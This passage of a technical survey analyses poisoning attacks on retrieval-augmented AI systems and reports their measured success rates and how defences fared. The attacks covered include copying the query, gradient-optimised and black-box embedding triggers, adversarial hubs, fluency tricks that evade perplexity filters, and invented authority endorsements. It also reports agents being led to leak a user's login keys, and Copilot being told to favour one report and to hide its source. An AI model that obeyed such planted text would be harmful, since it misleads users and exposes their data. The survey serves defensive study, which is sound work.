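In the hybrid search, with an instruction attached to each copied query, a single poisoned document was enough to reach the top ten for every SciFact query. Adding four more didn't increase exposure but pushed the legitimate documents further down. With five, ranking quality fell from 0.465 to 0.183, a loss of 61%. That is close to the loss in the example above, so the poisoned documents probably took the first five places for most queries.

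The drop in nDCG@10 overstates the loss of evidence. At least one relevant document was in the top ten for 66.3% of SciFact queries before the attack, and still for 54.7% with five poisoned documents. A system that passes ten results to its model would therefore often supply the evidence together with the poison, though one that passes only the first five would lose far more of the evidence.

The attacker wrote all five documents for the one query under test, so the 0.1% figure does not mean that random contamination at that rate would ruin a search. When Sung and colleagues poisoned every SciFact query at once, with 1,500 documents or 22% of the corpus, nDCG@10 fell only a little further, to 0.138. Most of the additional documents targeted other queries. Some did appear in results for queries they didn't target, mainly on NFCorpus. With the LSA search on NFCorpus, 80.5% of queries returned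 a document aimed at them, while 96.6% returned at least one poisoned document.

LSA dates from around 1990, so Sung and colleagues repeated the test with BGE-small, a compact modern embedding model. Five bare copies of the query gave an exposure of 100% on both collections. Ranking quality (nDCG@10) fell from 0.713 to 0.269 on SciFact and from 0.345 to 0.137 on NFCorpus. Attaching the instruction changed almost nothing on SciFact. On NFCorpus it weakened the attack, lowering exposure to 98.8% and raising nDCG@10 to 0.205. NFCorpus queries are very short, so the attached text probably made up most of each document and pulled its embedding away from the query.

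Sung and colleagues also attached harmless snippets from the corpus, cut to the same length, to test whether the instruction's malicious content mattered. BM25 ranked the documents almost identically either way. With LSA and the hybrid search, the instructions did more damage than the snippets, by 0.037 on NFCorpus and about 0.011 on SciFact. But the snippets contained no query words and did not match the instructions in topic or vocabulary, so the experiment gives no reason to think that search engines rank text higher because it is malicious.

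No language model read any of these results, so the figures concern the retrieval condition alone.

### Knowing part of the query

An attacker who can't predict the whole query may still guess a few of its words. Sung and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker two or four words drawn at random from each query, again with five documents per query and the hybrid search. They drew only from distinct words of at least three letters that occur in the corpus, and left out function words such as "the".

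On NFCorpus, knowing two words of the query gave an exposure of 84.8%. This doesn't show that an attacker needs only a hint, because the average NFCorpus query has just 2.5 such words. Two words covered all of them in 57.6% of the queries, and four words did in 90.7%, so the attacker usually had the full query.

Long queries give a fairer test. SciFact has 162 queries with at least eight usable words, averaging 10.6. Two random words, about a fifth of the total, gave an exposure of 39.5%, and four words, about two-fifths, gave 89.5%. The way BM25 scores documents helps explain why so few words can be enough. A genuine abstract on a related subject may contain only two or three of the query's words, so a text with four of them outscores many of the documents in the corpus, and it only needs to beat the tenth-best result.

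The attacker in this test drew words at random, but a real one would choose the words most likely to appear in a question. A product name is both predictable and rare. Sung and colleagues also tried giving the attacker the rarest words in each query, but they consider this attacker unrealistically well informed because identifying those words requires word counts from the corpus. That seems too cautious for a case like the pump, since an attacker could guess without statistics that "X200" is rarer than "warranty".

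The short queries are a misleading test of an attacker who knows only part of the query, but they are otherwise a fair test, because people do type two-word searches and an attacker can guess both words.

### Filtering by overlap and reranking for diversity

If poisoned documents contain too many of the query's words, an operator could reject documents that match the query too well. Sung and colleagues built such a filter. It computes the share of the query's words that each candidate document contains, giving rare words more weight, and rejects any whose share reaches a threshold. It goes down a list of 50 candidates until ten have passed.

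A threshold of 0.95 removed every full copy of the query on both collections, as expected, since the filter looks for exactly this kind of copying. But it also removed legitimate documents. Without any attack, the filter lowered nDCG@10 on SciFact from 0.465 to 0.440, which an operator might accept, but halved it on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134. When a query has only two words, a good answer usually contains both, so the filter discards many of the best results.

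The filter did worse against attackers who knew four words, since their documents overlap less with the query. At the same threshold, exposure to those documents was 78.0% on SciFact and 22.3% on NFCorpus. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 reduced exposure to 5.3% and 0.3%, but ranking quality on a clean corpus fell to 0.082 and 0.065, making the search nearly useless. No threshold worked well on both collections, because keyword search also uses overlap with the query to find relevant documents.

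Diversity reranking takes advantage of the fact that the poisoned documents resemble each other. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) builds the result list one document at a time. It takes the highest-scoring document first, and then repeatedly adds the candidate with the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest document already chosen

Sung and colleagues set λ to 0.7. Suppose a poisoned document with a relevance of 1 is already on the list. A second copy scores 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.40. A legitimate document with a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.43, so it ranks above the copy.

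The same rule does not move the first copy, because it makes its first choice by relevance alone and a copied query tends to have the highest relevance. Exposure therefore stayed at 100% on SciFact and 91.0% on NFCorpus. Ranking quality rose from 0.183 to 0.234 on SciFact, but only from 0.160 to 0.164 on NFCorpus.

MMR may still be worth using, as it added only about 1.5 milliseconds per query. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, a second poisoned text in the context raised the success rate considerably, so a reranker that lets through one copy instead of five could reduce false answers even if exposure stays the same. Sung and colleagues did not test whether it does. An attacker could reduce MMR's penalty by wording the five documents differently.

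### Does copying the query work?

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They describe copying the query as largely ineffective, with only modest gains. On ArguAna, a collection of debating arguments, a text that opened with the query reached the top five for only about 20% of queries. Their attack needs an opening that works for any attached text, including instructions unrelated to the query, and they used copying as the baseline.

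Chang and colleagues inserted one poisoned text per query and Sung and colleagues up to five. This difference explains little of the gap, since one text was enough for an exposure of 100% on SciFact and 89% on NFCorpus. The number of results matters more, because reaching the top ten is easier than reaching the top five, but it can't explain the whole gap. The longer version of *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) includes another experiment with one text and five results, in which copying the query worked almost every time.

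All the tests below used one poisoned text per query.

| Test | k | What the attacker copied | What came after it | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 10 | The whole query | An injected instruction | 100% |
| NFCorpus | 10 | The whole query | An injected instruction | 89% |
| ArguAna | 5 | At most 20 tokens | An unrelated instruction | About 20% |
| Natural Questions, MS-MARCO, HotpotQA | 5 | The whole question | A false claim on the same subject | 97% to 100% |
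| Company emails, four tasks | 5 | The whole question | An unrelated instruction | 100% |
| Company emails, self-spreading message | 5 | The whole question | An unrelated instruction | 56% to 63% |

The ArguAna figure stands out largely because the queries are so long. Each query is a complete argument, averaging 193 words, and the task is to find a counterargument. Chang and colleagues plotted results for openings of up to 20 tokens, so even the longest copied only about a tenth of a typical query. That is closer to the partial-knowledge test than to a full copy. An unrelated instruction of about 60 words followed the fragment, so most of the text was off the subject.

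The topics of the other documents matter more than corpus size, which does not explain the difference. ArguAna is small, while the three question-answering collections hold between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. But ArguAna contains arguments and counterarguments on the same topics, so many of its documents closely match the query, which makes it harder for a new document to rank highly.

The attached text affects a vector search more than a keyword search. BM25 ignores words that aren't in the query, except that they add to the text's length, but an embedding represents the whole text. In the question-answering experiment, the false claim was already on the right subject. Even without the copied question, it reached the top five for 56% of questions on Natural Questions, 46% on MS-MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA, so copying the question only had to lift it into the top five for the rest.

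The email tests show how attaching unrelated text affects a message's ranking when the attacker copies the whole question. Chang and colleagues planted a single message in a mailbox from the Enron email archive and had an AI agent answer questions about the user's work. In four of the five tasks, the message always reached the top five search results. In the fifth, the attached text was an instruction to reproduce the message in outgoing mail so that it would spread, and the search returned the message in 56% of cases with GPT-4o and 63% with GPT-4o-mini. The average similarity between the planted message and the query was 0.70 in that task and between 0.73 and 0.78 in the others, so a drop of a few hundredths can be enough to often keep a text out of the results. The agents also reworded questions before searching, so the copy no longer matched the search query exactly.

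The embedding model may also account for some of the difference. Chang and colleagues used gte-modernbert-base for ArguAna and the older Contriever for the question-answering experiment, and Sung and colleagues used neither. Nobody has repeated the ArguAna test with the queries copied in full, so it is unclear how much of the low figure comes from cutting them short.

The two sets of results are compatible. Copying a whole query usually gets a text retrieved if the rest of the text is on the subject or the search relies partly on keywords. Copying becomes unreliable when the attacker knows only a small part of a long query, or adds unrelated material to a text meant for a vector search. This favours attackers who want to plant a false answer, because their text is on the subject anyway.

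In the question-answering experiment, the search returned the poisoned text for nearly all questions, but Llama 2 7B gave the false answer to only 58% to 64% of them. Retrieval is harder for attackers who want to plant an instruction rather than a false answer. Chang and colleagues replaced the copied question in the self-spreading message with ten tokens chosen by an optimisation algorithm, which brought the message into the top five results every time.

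## Texts built to match a query's embedding

An attacker with access to an embedding model does not need to copy the question. A search algorithm can find a short string of words that, when added to almost any text, moves the text's embedding close to that of a chosen query, even if the string shares no words with the query and makes no sense to a reader. The result is an embedding collision, in which two texts with different meanings have nearly the same embedding.

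### Why different texts can have similar embeddings

An embedding has a fixed size, often 768 numbers, however long the text is. Much of the text's detail is therefore lost, and texts that differ only in the lost detail have similar embeddings. This does little harm with ordinary writing, because the model learned in training to preserve differences between subjects. But the training data contained few jumbles of unrelated words, so training did little to determine where their embeddings should lie. An attacker can search through millions of jumbles for one whose embedding is close enough to the query's.

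A jumble of words can match a query's embedding better than a copy of the question can, as a simplified calculation shows. Many embedding models compute a vector for each token and then average them. Suppose the query's embedding is (0, 1) and the attacker's text is a 60-word instruction on another subject, whose words average (1, 0). The two vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding ten words copied from the question, each with the vector (0, 5), brings the total to (60, 50) and the similarity to 0.64. Adding ten other words instead, each with the equally long vector (−3, 4), brings the total to (30, 40) and the similarity to 0.80. These words point less directly at the query, but the similarity is higher because they cancel part of the unrelated instruction's vector.

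Real models adjust each token's vector to its neighbours, so the arithmetic is less simple. The pattern still appears in the email experiment in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. For the self-spreading message, ten optimised tokens gave an average similarity of 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the longer copied question.

### GASLITE

Zhong and colleagues built texts of this kind in 2023 using the retriever's gradients, which estimate how the similarity score would respond to a small change in each input number. A token can only be replaced whole, so the method uses the gradients to shortlist the replacements it estimates would raise the score most. It then tries them, keeps the best and repeats.

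*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024), presented at the ACM CCS security conference in October 2025, introduced an improved version of this method called GASLITE. GASLITE replaces several tokens per round and averages the gradients over many slight variants of the text, which makes the shortlist more reliable. It also checks that its tokens survive conversion into text and back, because the attacker uploads text and a retriever may split it into different tokens from the ones the attacker chose. This mismatch was the main reason the older method sometimes did worse than pasting in the query.

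One passage can target many queries at once, because the average similarity between a passage p and n queries equals the similarity between p and the queries' average:

(1/n) Σ (qᵢ · p) = ((1/n) Σ qᵢ) · p

The attacker averages the embeddings of some sample queries and builds a text whose embedding matches the average. An attacker who can add ten passages sorts the sample queries into ten groups of similar queries and builds one passage for each group.

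Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine embedding models on the 8.8 million passages of MS-MARCO. Each poisoned passage began with a fixed harmful statement, followed by a trigger of 100 optimised tokens.

| What the attacker knows | Poisoned passages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | First place for every query, on all nine models |
| The subject, with sample queries about it | 10 | Top ten for over half of unseen queries, on six of nine models |
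| A broad sample of queries on all subjects | 100 | Top ten for 5% to 20% of unseen queries, on most models |

The middle row matters most in practice, since an attacker can usually guess what people will ask about but not how they will word it. In one test, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and added ten passages promoting it. The passages never reached the top ten for questions about buying a phone until triggers were added, when the brand appeared there for 76% of questions. This was about as often as the iPhone, whose keywords appeared in some 115,000 passages. However, a language model had written all the questions, and the researchers used half to optimise the attack and the other half to test it. Questions from real customers would probably vary more.

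Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested ten passages about Harry Potter that they had built for MS-MARCO queries. They hid the passages in the text of the novels and uploaded it to OpenWebUI, a popular chat program with built-in document search. The program split the text into chunks in its usual way, but its search still returned a poisoned passage for 65% of 20 new questions, and the answers were hostile to the character for 35%.

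GASLITE needs the embedding model's parameters, which anyone can download for many popular models. How well it works depends a lot on the model. Contriever, the retriever in the PoisonedRAG experiments, was exceptionally easy to attack, and a single passage reached the top ten for every unseen query on a subject. Even a harmful statement followed by a plain copy of the query reached the top ten 96% of the time, compared with 31% to 90% on the other eight models. The near-perfect retrieval in the PoisonedRAG experiments may therefore be partly due to the choice of retriever.

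Part of the explanation is that Contriever compares texts by the dot product, which, unlike cosine similarity, doesn't divide by the vectors' lengths. Doubling a text's vector therefore doubles its score, so an attacker can look for texts with unusually long vectors. An operator can also look for these texts and filter them out. On a related model, Ben-Tov and Sharif removed every passage whose vector was longer than any genuine one. After they adapted the attack to keep its vectors short, it reached the top ten for only 9.6% of queries.

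Some models that use cosine similarity place all texts in a narrow region of the embedding space, so even two random texts look fairly similar. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that these models tend to be easier to attack, perhaps because one well-placed passage is close to more queries.

### A trigger for any text

Many systems use commercial embedding models whose parameters are secret. The attack by Chang and colleagues works on these as well, because it needs only the service that turns texts into embeddings, which anyone can buy. It attaches a short trigger to a text of the attacker's choice, usually an instruction, and finds the trigger by repeated sampling:

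1. The algorithm starts with ten empty positions and treats every token as equally likely in each.
2. It draws 5,000 random triggers, attaches each to the attack text and gets the embeddings from the service.
3. It scores each embedding by its similarity to the target query and keeps the best fifth.
4. It makes the tokens that occur often in the kept triggers more likely in the same positions, then draws again.

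The search runs for 30 rounds and returns the best trigger found. This procedure, the cross-entropy method, comes from research on simulating rare events. It takes at most 150,000 requests, which cost about $0.21 in total with OpenAI's or Voyage AI's cheaper embedding models because the texts are short. The attacker never sees the corpus or sends a query to the target system.

Chang and colleagues tested the attack on 11 public corpora, with 100 queries from each and one injected document per query. The injected instruction never reached the top five results without a trigger, but a trigger of five to ten tokens put it there almost every time on seven of the corpora. On MS-MARCO and ArguAna, it needed a trigger of about 15 tokens to reach the top five more than 80% of the time.

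The version without a trigger failed completely, but its text had nothing to do with the query. The PoisonedRAG experiments showed that a false claim on the query's subject often needs no trigger.

Newer and larger embedding models were no safer. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, the attack succeeded every time against seven of eight models and 90% of the time against the eighth, from OpenAI. But the attacker has to know which model the target uses. Triggers made for the other seven models worked on OpenAI's only 0% to 30% of the time. Triggers made for OpenAI's model transferred better, working 60% to 100% of the time on six of the others but only 20% on Contriever. All these figures are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten queries per pair of models, so differences between individual pairs are unreliable. An attacker who doesn't know the model could still make a trigger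 for each likely candidate, at about $0.21 apiece, if the corpus accepts that many documents.

The tests also used vector search alone. A jumble that shares no words with the query would rank low in a keyword search, which would lower its place in a merged ranking. Chang and colleagues say they did not test hybrid search or reranking.

In the most serious email test, a single planted message led a team of AI agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to send out the user's secret login keys in up to 80% of runs.

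### Corpus competition

Chang and colleagues measured "corpus competition" to explain why some queries resisted the attack. They define it as the similarity between the query and the lowest-ranked genuine document in the top-k. In the warranty example, it was 0.74, the score the new wiki page had to beat.

On MS-MARCO, competition averaged 0.82 for the queries where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. On the medical collection NFCorpus, it averaged about 0.64 and the attack never failed. Corpus size did not correlate with success. FEVER, with 5.4 million documents, was about as vulnerable as NFCorpus, which has fewer than 4,000.

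These corpora differ in subject as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a single corpus grows. Qian (2026) tested that in *SilentRetrieval*, using a different attack and adding Wikipedia passages to a corpus in stages. As the corpus grew 210-fold, from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the share of queries with the poisoned text in the top ten fell by only 12 points, from 86% to 74%. It probably fell because some of the new passages were about the same subjects as the queries and competed with the poisoned text for those places.

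Several good documents on a subject therefore help an operator much more than many documents on other subjects. Having several good documents on the subject also weakened the PoisonedRAG attack.

### Hubs

A hub is an entry in a vector index that appears in the results for many unrelated queries. Hubs occur naturally in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, where a few points lie unusually close to many others. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* that an attacker can make one on purpose. They averaged the embeddings of 100 random image captions and slightly altered the pixels of a picture until its embedding came close to that average. In a search over 5,000 images, the picture ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions, compared with 102 for the most frequent natural hub.

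Text hubs are much weaker than image hubs. An attacker can adjust a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole token, so it is harder to give text a precise embedding. When Ben-Tov and Sharif used a single passage to target queries on all subjects, the passage reached the top ten for almost none of them on most models. A text hub that targets one subject is more realistic.

A hub can be detected by how often it appears in search results. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a free scanner based on this idea, released in February 2026 by a team mostly from the network company Cisco. The scanner runs thousands of sample queries against an index and counts how often each entry appears, giving more weight to high ranks. It then measures how far each count lies above the median. It also checks whether the queries that return an entry cover many unrelated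 subjects, as one would expect for a hub but not for a good document on a single subject, such as pumps.

In a test by Habler and colleagues, with ten hubs planted among about 5,000 images, a review of the ten highest-scoring entries found nine of the hubs. That is 90% recall at an alert budget of 0.2%. A review of the top 20 found all ten. In a text corpus of the same size, the five planted hubs were the five highest-scoring entries. At the same 0.2% budget, an operator with a million documents would have to review 2,000, although a fixed score threshold might shorten the list. In a million clean MS-MARCO passages, no entry scored above 10, while the planted hubs in the other corpora had scored 13 to 17.

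The planted hubs were ideal vectors, however, which may not exactly match the vector of any actual image or text. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) tested both ideal hubs and hubs made of real tokens against a similar check that runs before a document enters the index. The check uses a list of 5,571 test queries and the score needed to enter the top ten for each, which is the same quantity as corpus competition. It holds back a new document that would enter the top ten for too many of these queries, and the limit came to about four. The check caught every ideal hub that targeted queries on all subjects. For hubs made of real tokens, it caught 91% on average over five runs and 79% in the worst run.

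The check adds about 3% to indexing time, and it held back about 1% of ordinary documents. But it held back 86% of natural hubs, the 1% of genuine documents that searches return most often. In a company's corpus, these hubs might include some of the most useful pages, so someone would have to review them or their source would have to be marked as trusted.

Hubs that target one subject are harder to find. Habler and colleagues planted ten of these in an index with 15 harmless hubs, and all ten alerts were for harmless hubs. A scan that used only queries on the targeted subject found all ten planted hubs. Pathak and Sharma found no reliable benefit from checking subjects separately, because in their corpora a text that matched many queries on one subject also matched enough others to exceed the general limit. The exception was a narrow collection of COVID-19 papers, where both kinds of check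 could miss a hub.

Neither tool is meant to catch texts aimed at a single query, like those of Chang and colleagues, because such texts may appear in the results no more often than ordinary documents.

### Do these texts look ordinary?

Most optimised triggers do not look ordinary. For example, one of GASLITE's Harry Potter triggers is a string of words about wizards, tickets and films with a stray number in the middle. A perplexity filter catches such text easily. A perplexity of 30 means that a language model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens, and gibberish can score in the hundreds or thousands.

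Simple changes can get poisoned text past the perplexity filter. Chang and colleagues repeated the poisoned text several times within the document, which brought its perplexity below that of genuine documents because repetition is easy for a language model to predict. A human reader would still notice the repetition. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried triggers of only ten tokens and, separately, added perplexity to the score that GASLITE optimises. Both versions kept most of their success after filtering.

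SilentRetrieval requires fluency from the start. It takes the genuine passage that ranks first for the query, trims it to about 100 tokens and replaces up to three tokens at a time, rejecting any version with a perplexity above 50. A language model then adds a sentence that states the false answer in the style of the passage. Qian compared SilentRetrieval with four earlier attacks on Natural Questions, using one poisoned document per query. One of them, Joint-GCG, optimises a text for the retriever and the answering model together. Ten people with experience in language research rated 150 documents of each of four kinds without knowing which were genuine.

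| Documents | Perplexity | In the top ten | Rated suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine passages | 28 | – | 7% |
| SilentRetrieval | 32 | 85% | 15% |
| GASLITE | 39 | 77% | – |
| Joint-GCG | 156 | 81% | – |
| PoisonedRAG | 413 | 79% | 57% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 847 | 72% | 83% |

The figure for PoisonedRAG is presumably for its white-box version, whose texts open with garbled words, since the black-box version reads as normal English. SilentRetrieval's documents nearly pass as genuine, but the raters found them suspicious twice as often as real passages (22 times versus 11), though chance could just barely explain the difference.

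This fluency makes the attack somewhat less successful. When Qian lowered the perplexity limit from 80 to 30, the share of queries with the poisoned text in the top ten fell from 88% to 76%, and the share of false answers fell from 59% to 49%. Each document took about 15 minutes to optimise, compared with 26 seconds for a white-box PoisonedRAG text, and the attacker needs the parameters of the target retriever or a similar one. Documents made for Contriever reached the top ten for an average of 65% of queries on five other retrievers.

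It isn't clear how much of this effort is necessary. Qian reports that the same genuine passage, with a false sentence added but no optimised words, reached the top ten for 38% of queries. That is surprisingly low for a passage that ranked first before the addition.

Unlike Chang and colleagues, Qian tested other kinds of search. Adding a keyword search lowered the share in the top ten from 85% to 79%, adding a reranker lowered it to 73%, and adding both lowered it to 67%. Keyword search probably has so little effect because the poisoned document starts out as a relevant passage and already contains many of the query's words. An attacker who also optimised against the reranker raised the share back to 79%, taking 42 minutes per document.

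Poisoned texts that all contain the same question have similar embeddings, so a filter can look for the question or for a tight cluster of documents. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid both signs. It joins pieces of a true text to pieces of a false one and replaces words in the true part so that the ten documents for a question spread out in the embedding space. On HotpotQA, it produced the false answer in 62% of cases with GPT-5.4-mini and 55% with Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over seven defences. A simple filter that looks for the question cut PoisonedRAG's success to under 10% on both models but left CamoDocs above 70%. CamoDocs was much weaker on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, where its success averaged about 25% to 35% for three open models.

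CamoDocs evades these filters even though its text is not fluent. A step that prefers more readable replacements reduces the text's average perplexity from 739 to 401, still far above normal prose. In one published example, a passage about a music album mentions Skype, Snapchat and the programming tool PowerShell for no reason. None of the seven defences was a perplexity filter.

Absolute perplexity values aren't comparable between studies, though. Using the same language model as Qian, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, measured an average of 143 for genuine documents, five times Qian's figure. Their gradient-based triggers ranged from 86, below the genuine documents, to 12,021, depending on the corpus, the retriever under attack and whether the trigger was spread through the document. They also trained a language model to rewrite documents so that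 a retriever would return them for a given query even though they didn't contain the query. Those texts averaged 74 on Natural Questions and 53 on FiQA, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would have let them through.

### Defences that work on embeddings

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences that target the trigger's effect on the embedding, regardless of its wording. One of them, RAGPart, relies on the fact that a fragment of a document usually has an embedding close to that of the whole. It splits each document into N fragments, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings of every combination of k fragments. With N = 5 and k = 3, each document has ten averages. The system searches with all ten and returns the documents that appear most often in the results.

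If the trigger sits in one fragment, it is absent from four of the ten averages and has only a third of the weight in the other six. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that an average is harmful only if it contains at least two poisoned fragments. Under that assumption, two poisoned fragments make three of the ten averages harmful, and the results from the other seven win the vote. With three poisoned fragments, seven averages are harmful and the guarantee no longer holds.

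An attacker might therefore spread the trigger over the whole document. Chang and colleagues scattered the ten tokens of their triggers at random through the attack text. The search still returned the text in 80% to 91% of cases on five of eight embedding models, but in only 6% on OpenAI's. Pathmanathan and colleagues also tested a scattered trigger and report that RAGPart still worked, but they had not optimised the trigger to defeat the averaging.

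RAGMask runs at query time. It retrieves more documents than it needs, hides a few tokens at a time in each one, and measures how much the document's similarity to the query drops. A large drop suggests that the hidden tokens are responsible for the document's rank, so RAGMask removes them and ranks the documents again. With 20 documents of 200 tokens and five tokens hidden at a time, this requires 800 extra embeddings per query. RAGPart does most of its computation in advance but has to store and search ten vectors per document instead of one.

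Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences on Natural Questions and FiQA with four retrievers. They inserted triggers into random documents unrelated to the query and counted how often the search returned those documents. Both defences lowered that count for every type of attack, including copied questions, which paraphrasing and perplexity filters did not stop. RAGPart blocked slightly more of the attacks, while RAGMask harmed normal searches less.

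Their test favours the defences, because an irrelevant document ranks well only because of its trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can stop a statement like "The capital of France is Berlin". Every part of that sentence is about the query, so averaging its fragments doesn't move its embedding away from the query's, and hiding words lowers its score no more than it lowers the score of the true sentence about Paris. A false warranty period for the X200 would pass both defences for the same reason.

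## Copied titles and borrowed authority

A false warranty page that passes every filter described so far still has to compete with the genuine manual in the model's context. An attacker can improve its chances by making it look like it came from a trustworthy source. The easiest way is to give it the manual's title, "X200 Service Manual".

### What a copied title does

The title first affects the search. When a splitter cuts up a document, most chunks lose the title. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) note in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* that production systems therefore commonly put the document's title and section headings in front of each chunk before indexing it. With the keyword weights from the pump example, a single "X200" in the title adds about 6 points to a chunk that never names the pump, twice as much as a mention of "warranty". In a vector search, the title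 pulls the chunk's embedding towards questions about the pump.

Kuehlkamp and colleagues measured the effect on honest documents by comparing real headings with headings shuffled between documents, which add a similar amount of text but no information. On a scale from 0 to 1, real headings improved ranking quality by 0.010 for 200 Wikipedia articles and 0.016 for 1,585 research papers. These gains are small but statistically significant. A copied title mainly helps the false page outrank documents with different titles. It gives the page no lead over the genuine manual, whose chunks have the same title.

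Labels written for a particular query can be more effective. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) tested systems that search images together with their captions. With the images unchanged, one false caption per query appeared in the results for over 35% of queries on one dataset with every retriever tested, and for up to 90% on another with some retrievers.

The title also affects the model, which reads it along with the text and may treat the text as coming from the source the title names. Anyone can type a title, but web domains and digital signatures are harder to forge because the attacker would need control of the domain or the signer's private key.

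A look-alike title may not be enough to suppress the real document. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested Microsoft 365 Copilot with a fictional company in which Eve, a saleswoman, shares a false sales report with nearly the same title as the genuine one by her manager, Alice. Copilot retrieved both reports and attributed each set of claims to its author by name, so a reader could see the conflict.

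Copilot's answer used Eve's report instead of Alice's only after Eve added a sentence claiming that her report took precedence over all other documents. Another sentence, which cited privacy, stopped Copilot from naming its source. These additions made the attack a prompt injection, and the title only helped get the report retrieved. The paper illustrates these outcomes with example conversations, which don't show how often each attack works.

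### AuthChain: one document with an invented endorsement

Authority can also come from the body of the text, without any instruction to the model. Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, designed an attack called AuthChain for an attacker who can add only one document per question. That document has to outweigh several honest ones and whatever the model learned in training. AuthChain uses GPT-4 to write it in three stages:

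1. GPT-4 works out what the question asks for, which people or things it names and how they are related. It then writes a passage that gives the false answer.
2. It checks whether the passage covers all of those names and relations, and revises it if not. This took 1.3 rounds on average. The result is the "chain of evidence".
3. It writes a second passage in which a suitable institution has recently confirmed the false answer.

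The poisoned document combines a chain of claims with an endorsement. Suppose a customer asks who makes the motor in the pump that replaced the X200. The legitimate documents might include one page that names the new pump and another that names its motor supplier. The chain covers both steps in one paragraph, so it matches more of the question than either page does. The endorsement is a claim that a trade association confirmed the supplier this spring.

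The test used the same 100 questions per dataset as the PoisonedRAG experiments, the full corpora, the Contriever retriever and the top five results. Each attack used one document per question. The table shows averages over six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. HijackRAG is an earlier attack that combines the question with an injected instruction.

| Poisoned text | Natural Questions: retrieved | Success | MS-MARCO: retrieved | Success | HotpotQA: retrieved | Success |
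|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 97% | 56% | 93% | 45% | 100% | 60% |
| HijackRAG | 87% | 44% | 81% | 36% | 100% | 56% |
| Chain alone | 93% | 62% | 89% | 57% | 99% | 73% |
| Endorsement alone | 65% | 55% | 68% | 58% | 99% | 77% |
| AuthChain | 94% | 78% | 91% | 82% | 98% | 87% |

On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, the search returned the endorsement for only about two-thirds of questions. Dividing the success rate by the retrieval rate suggests that the endorsement worked about 85% of the time once retrieved, compared with about 65% for the chain. So the chain seems to contribute more to retrieval and the endorsement more to persuasion. This calculation is rough, partly because the search may have returned the endorsement mostly for questions where the competing documents were weak. Llama 3 70B also gave the false answer to 69% of MS-MARCO questions, although the search returned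 the endorsement for only 68%, so at least one of those answers had another cause.

Because the other attacks were limited to one document, these results don't show whether one AuthChain document works as well as several ordinary ones. The original PoisonedRAG experiment allows a rough comparison because it used the same questions, retriever and number of retrieved results. With GPT-4, one AuthChain document succeeded on 75% of the questions from Natural Questions, 86% from HotpotQA and 84% from MS-MARCO. These rates are 7 to 22 percentage points lower than those for five PoisonedRAG texts in the original experiment.

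Rewording the question changed AuthChain's success rate by at most six points for any model. Adding three rounds of related conversation before the question had a larger effect, lowering the rate with GPT-3.5 from 74–90% to 54–61%. Two defences that make the model explain its choice of evidence or check it against its own knowledge also lowered the average success rate to 29–46%, depending on the dataset.

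Another experiment in *One Shot Dominance* used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without documents. The researchers changed the answer in genuine passages to a false one, then made a second version with an endorsement. When three-quarters of the documents were correct, GPT-4o gave the false answer for 2.5% of questions without the endorsement and 46.1% with it. GPT-4's rate rose from 16.8% to 42.9%.

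Models may be deferring to authority here, but the endorsement also repeats the false answer and ties it directly to the question. A genuine passage with one detail changed may mention the answer only in passing. The experiment didn't include an equally direct sentence that named no institution, so we can't tell how much the institution's name contributed.

Rewriting correct documents as chains of evidence also helps. When three-quarters of the documents were false, it raised the models' average accuracy from 72.8% to 83.2%. A company could apply this to its warranty page by putting the product, purchase date and warranty period in one paragraph.

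The documents in *ToxicRAG*, a later attack, claim the backing of several authorities instead of one. The attack matched or beat the best of four rivals, including AuthChain, in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 11 points. But its documents also describe made-up events that supposedly made the old answer obsolete, so the extra authorities may not explain the results.

### Shown sources as a guide for attackers

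An attacker can publish on a site that the system already uses instead of inventing an institution. Many AI search products list the pages behind each answer so users can check them. *The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the list also shows an attacker which sites to target, and that some of those sites let anyone publish. In a pilot test, the researchers invented a person called Vyrelin Drosamir and posted a profile on LinkedIn and Wikipedia. Both ChatGPT and Perplexity used the profile in their answers.

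The full attack also uses the wording of the pages that a system shows. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, identifies which phrases in those pages correspond to which parts of the question. It then writes false documents that use similar phrasing and describe the correct answer as outdated.

In offline tests with five poisoned documents per question and GPT-4o writing the answers, accuracy fell from 48–58% to 15–17% on Natural Questions and from 45–54% to 4–8% on HotpotQA, depending on the retriever. Choi and colleagues also report attack success rates, but they count an attack as successful whenever the system retrieves a poisoned document and its response lacks the correct answer. Even with a clean corpus, the system failed to answer about half the questions in Natural Questions correctly, so the fall in accuracy is the better measure.

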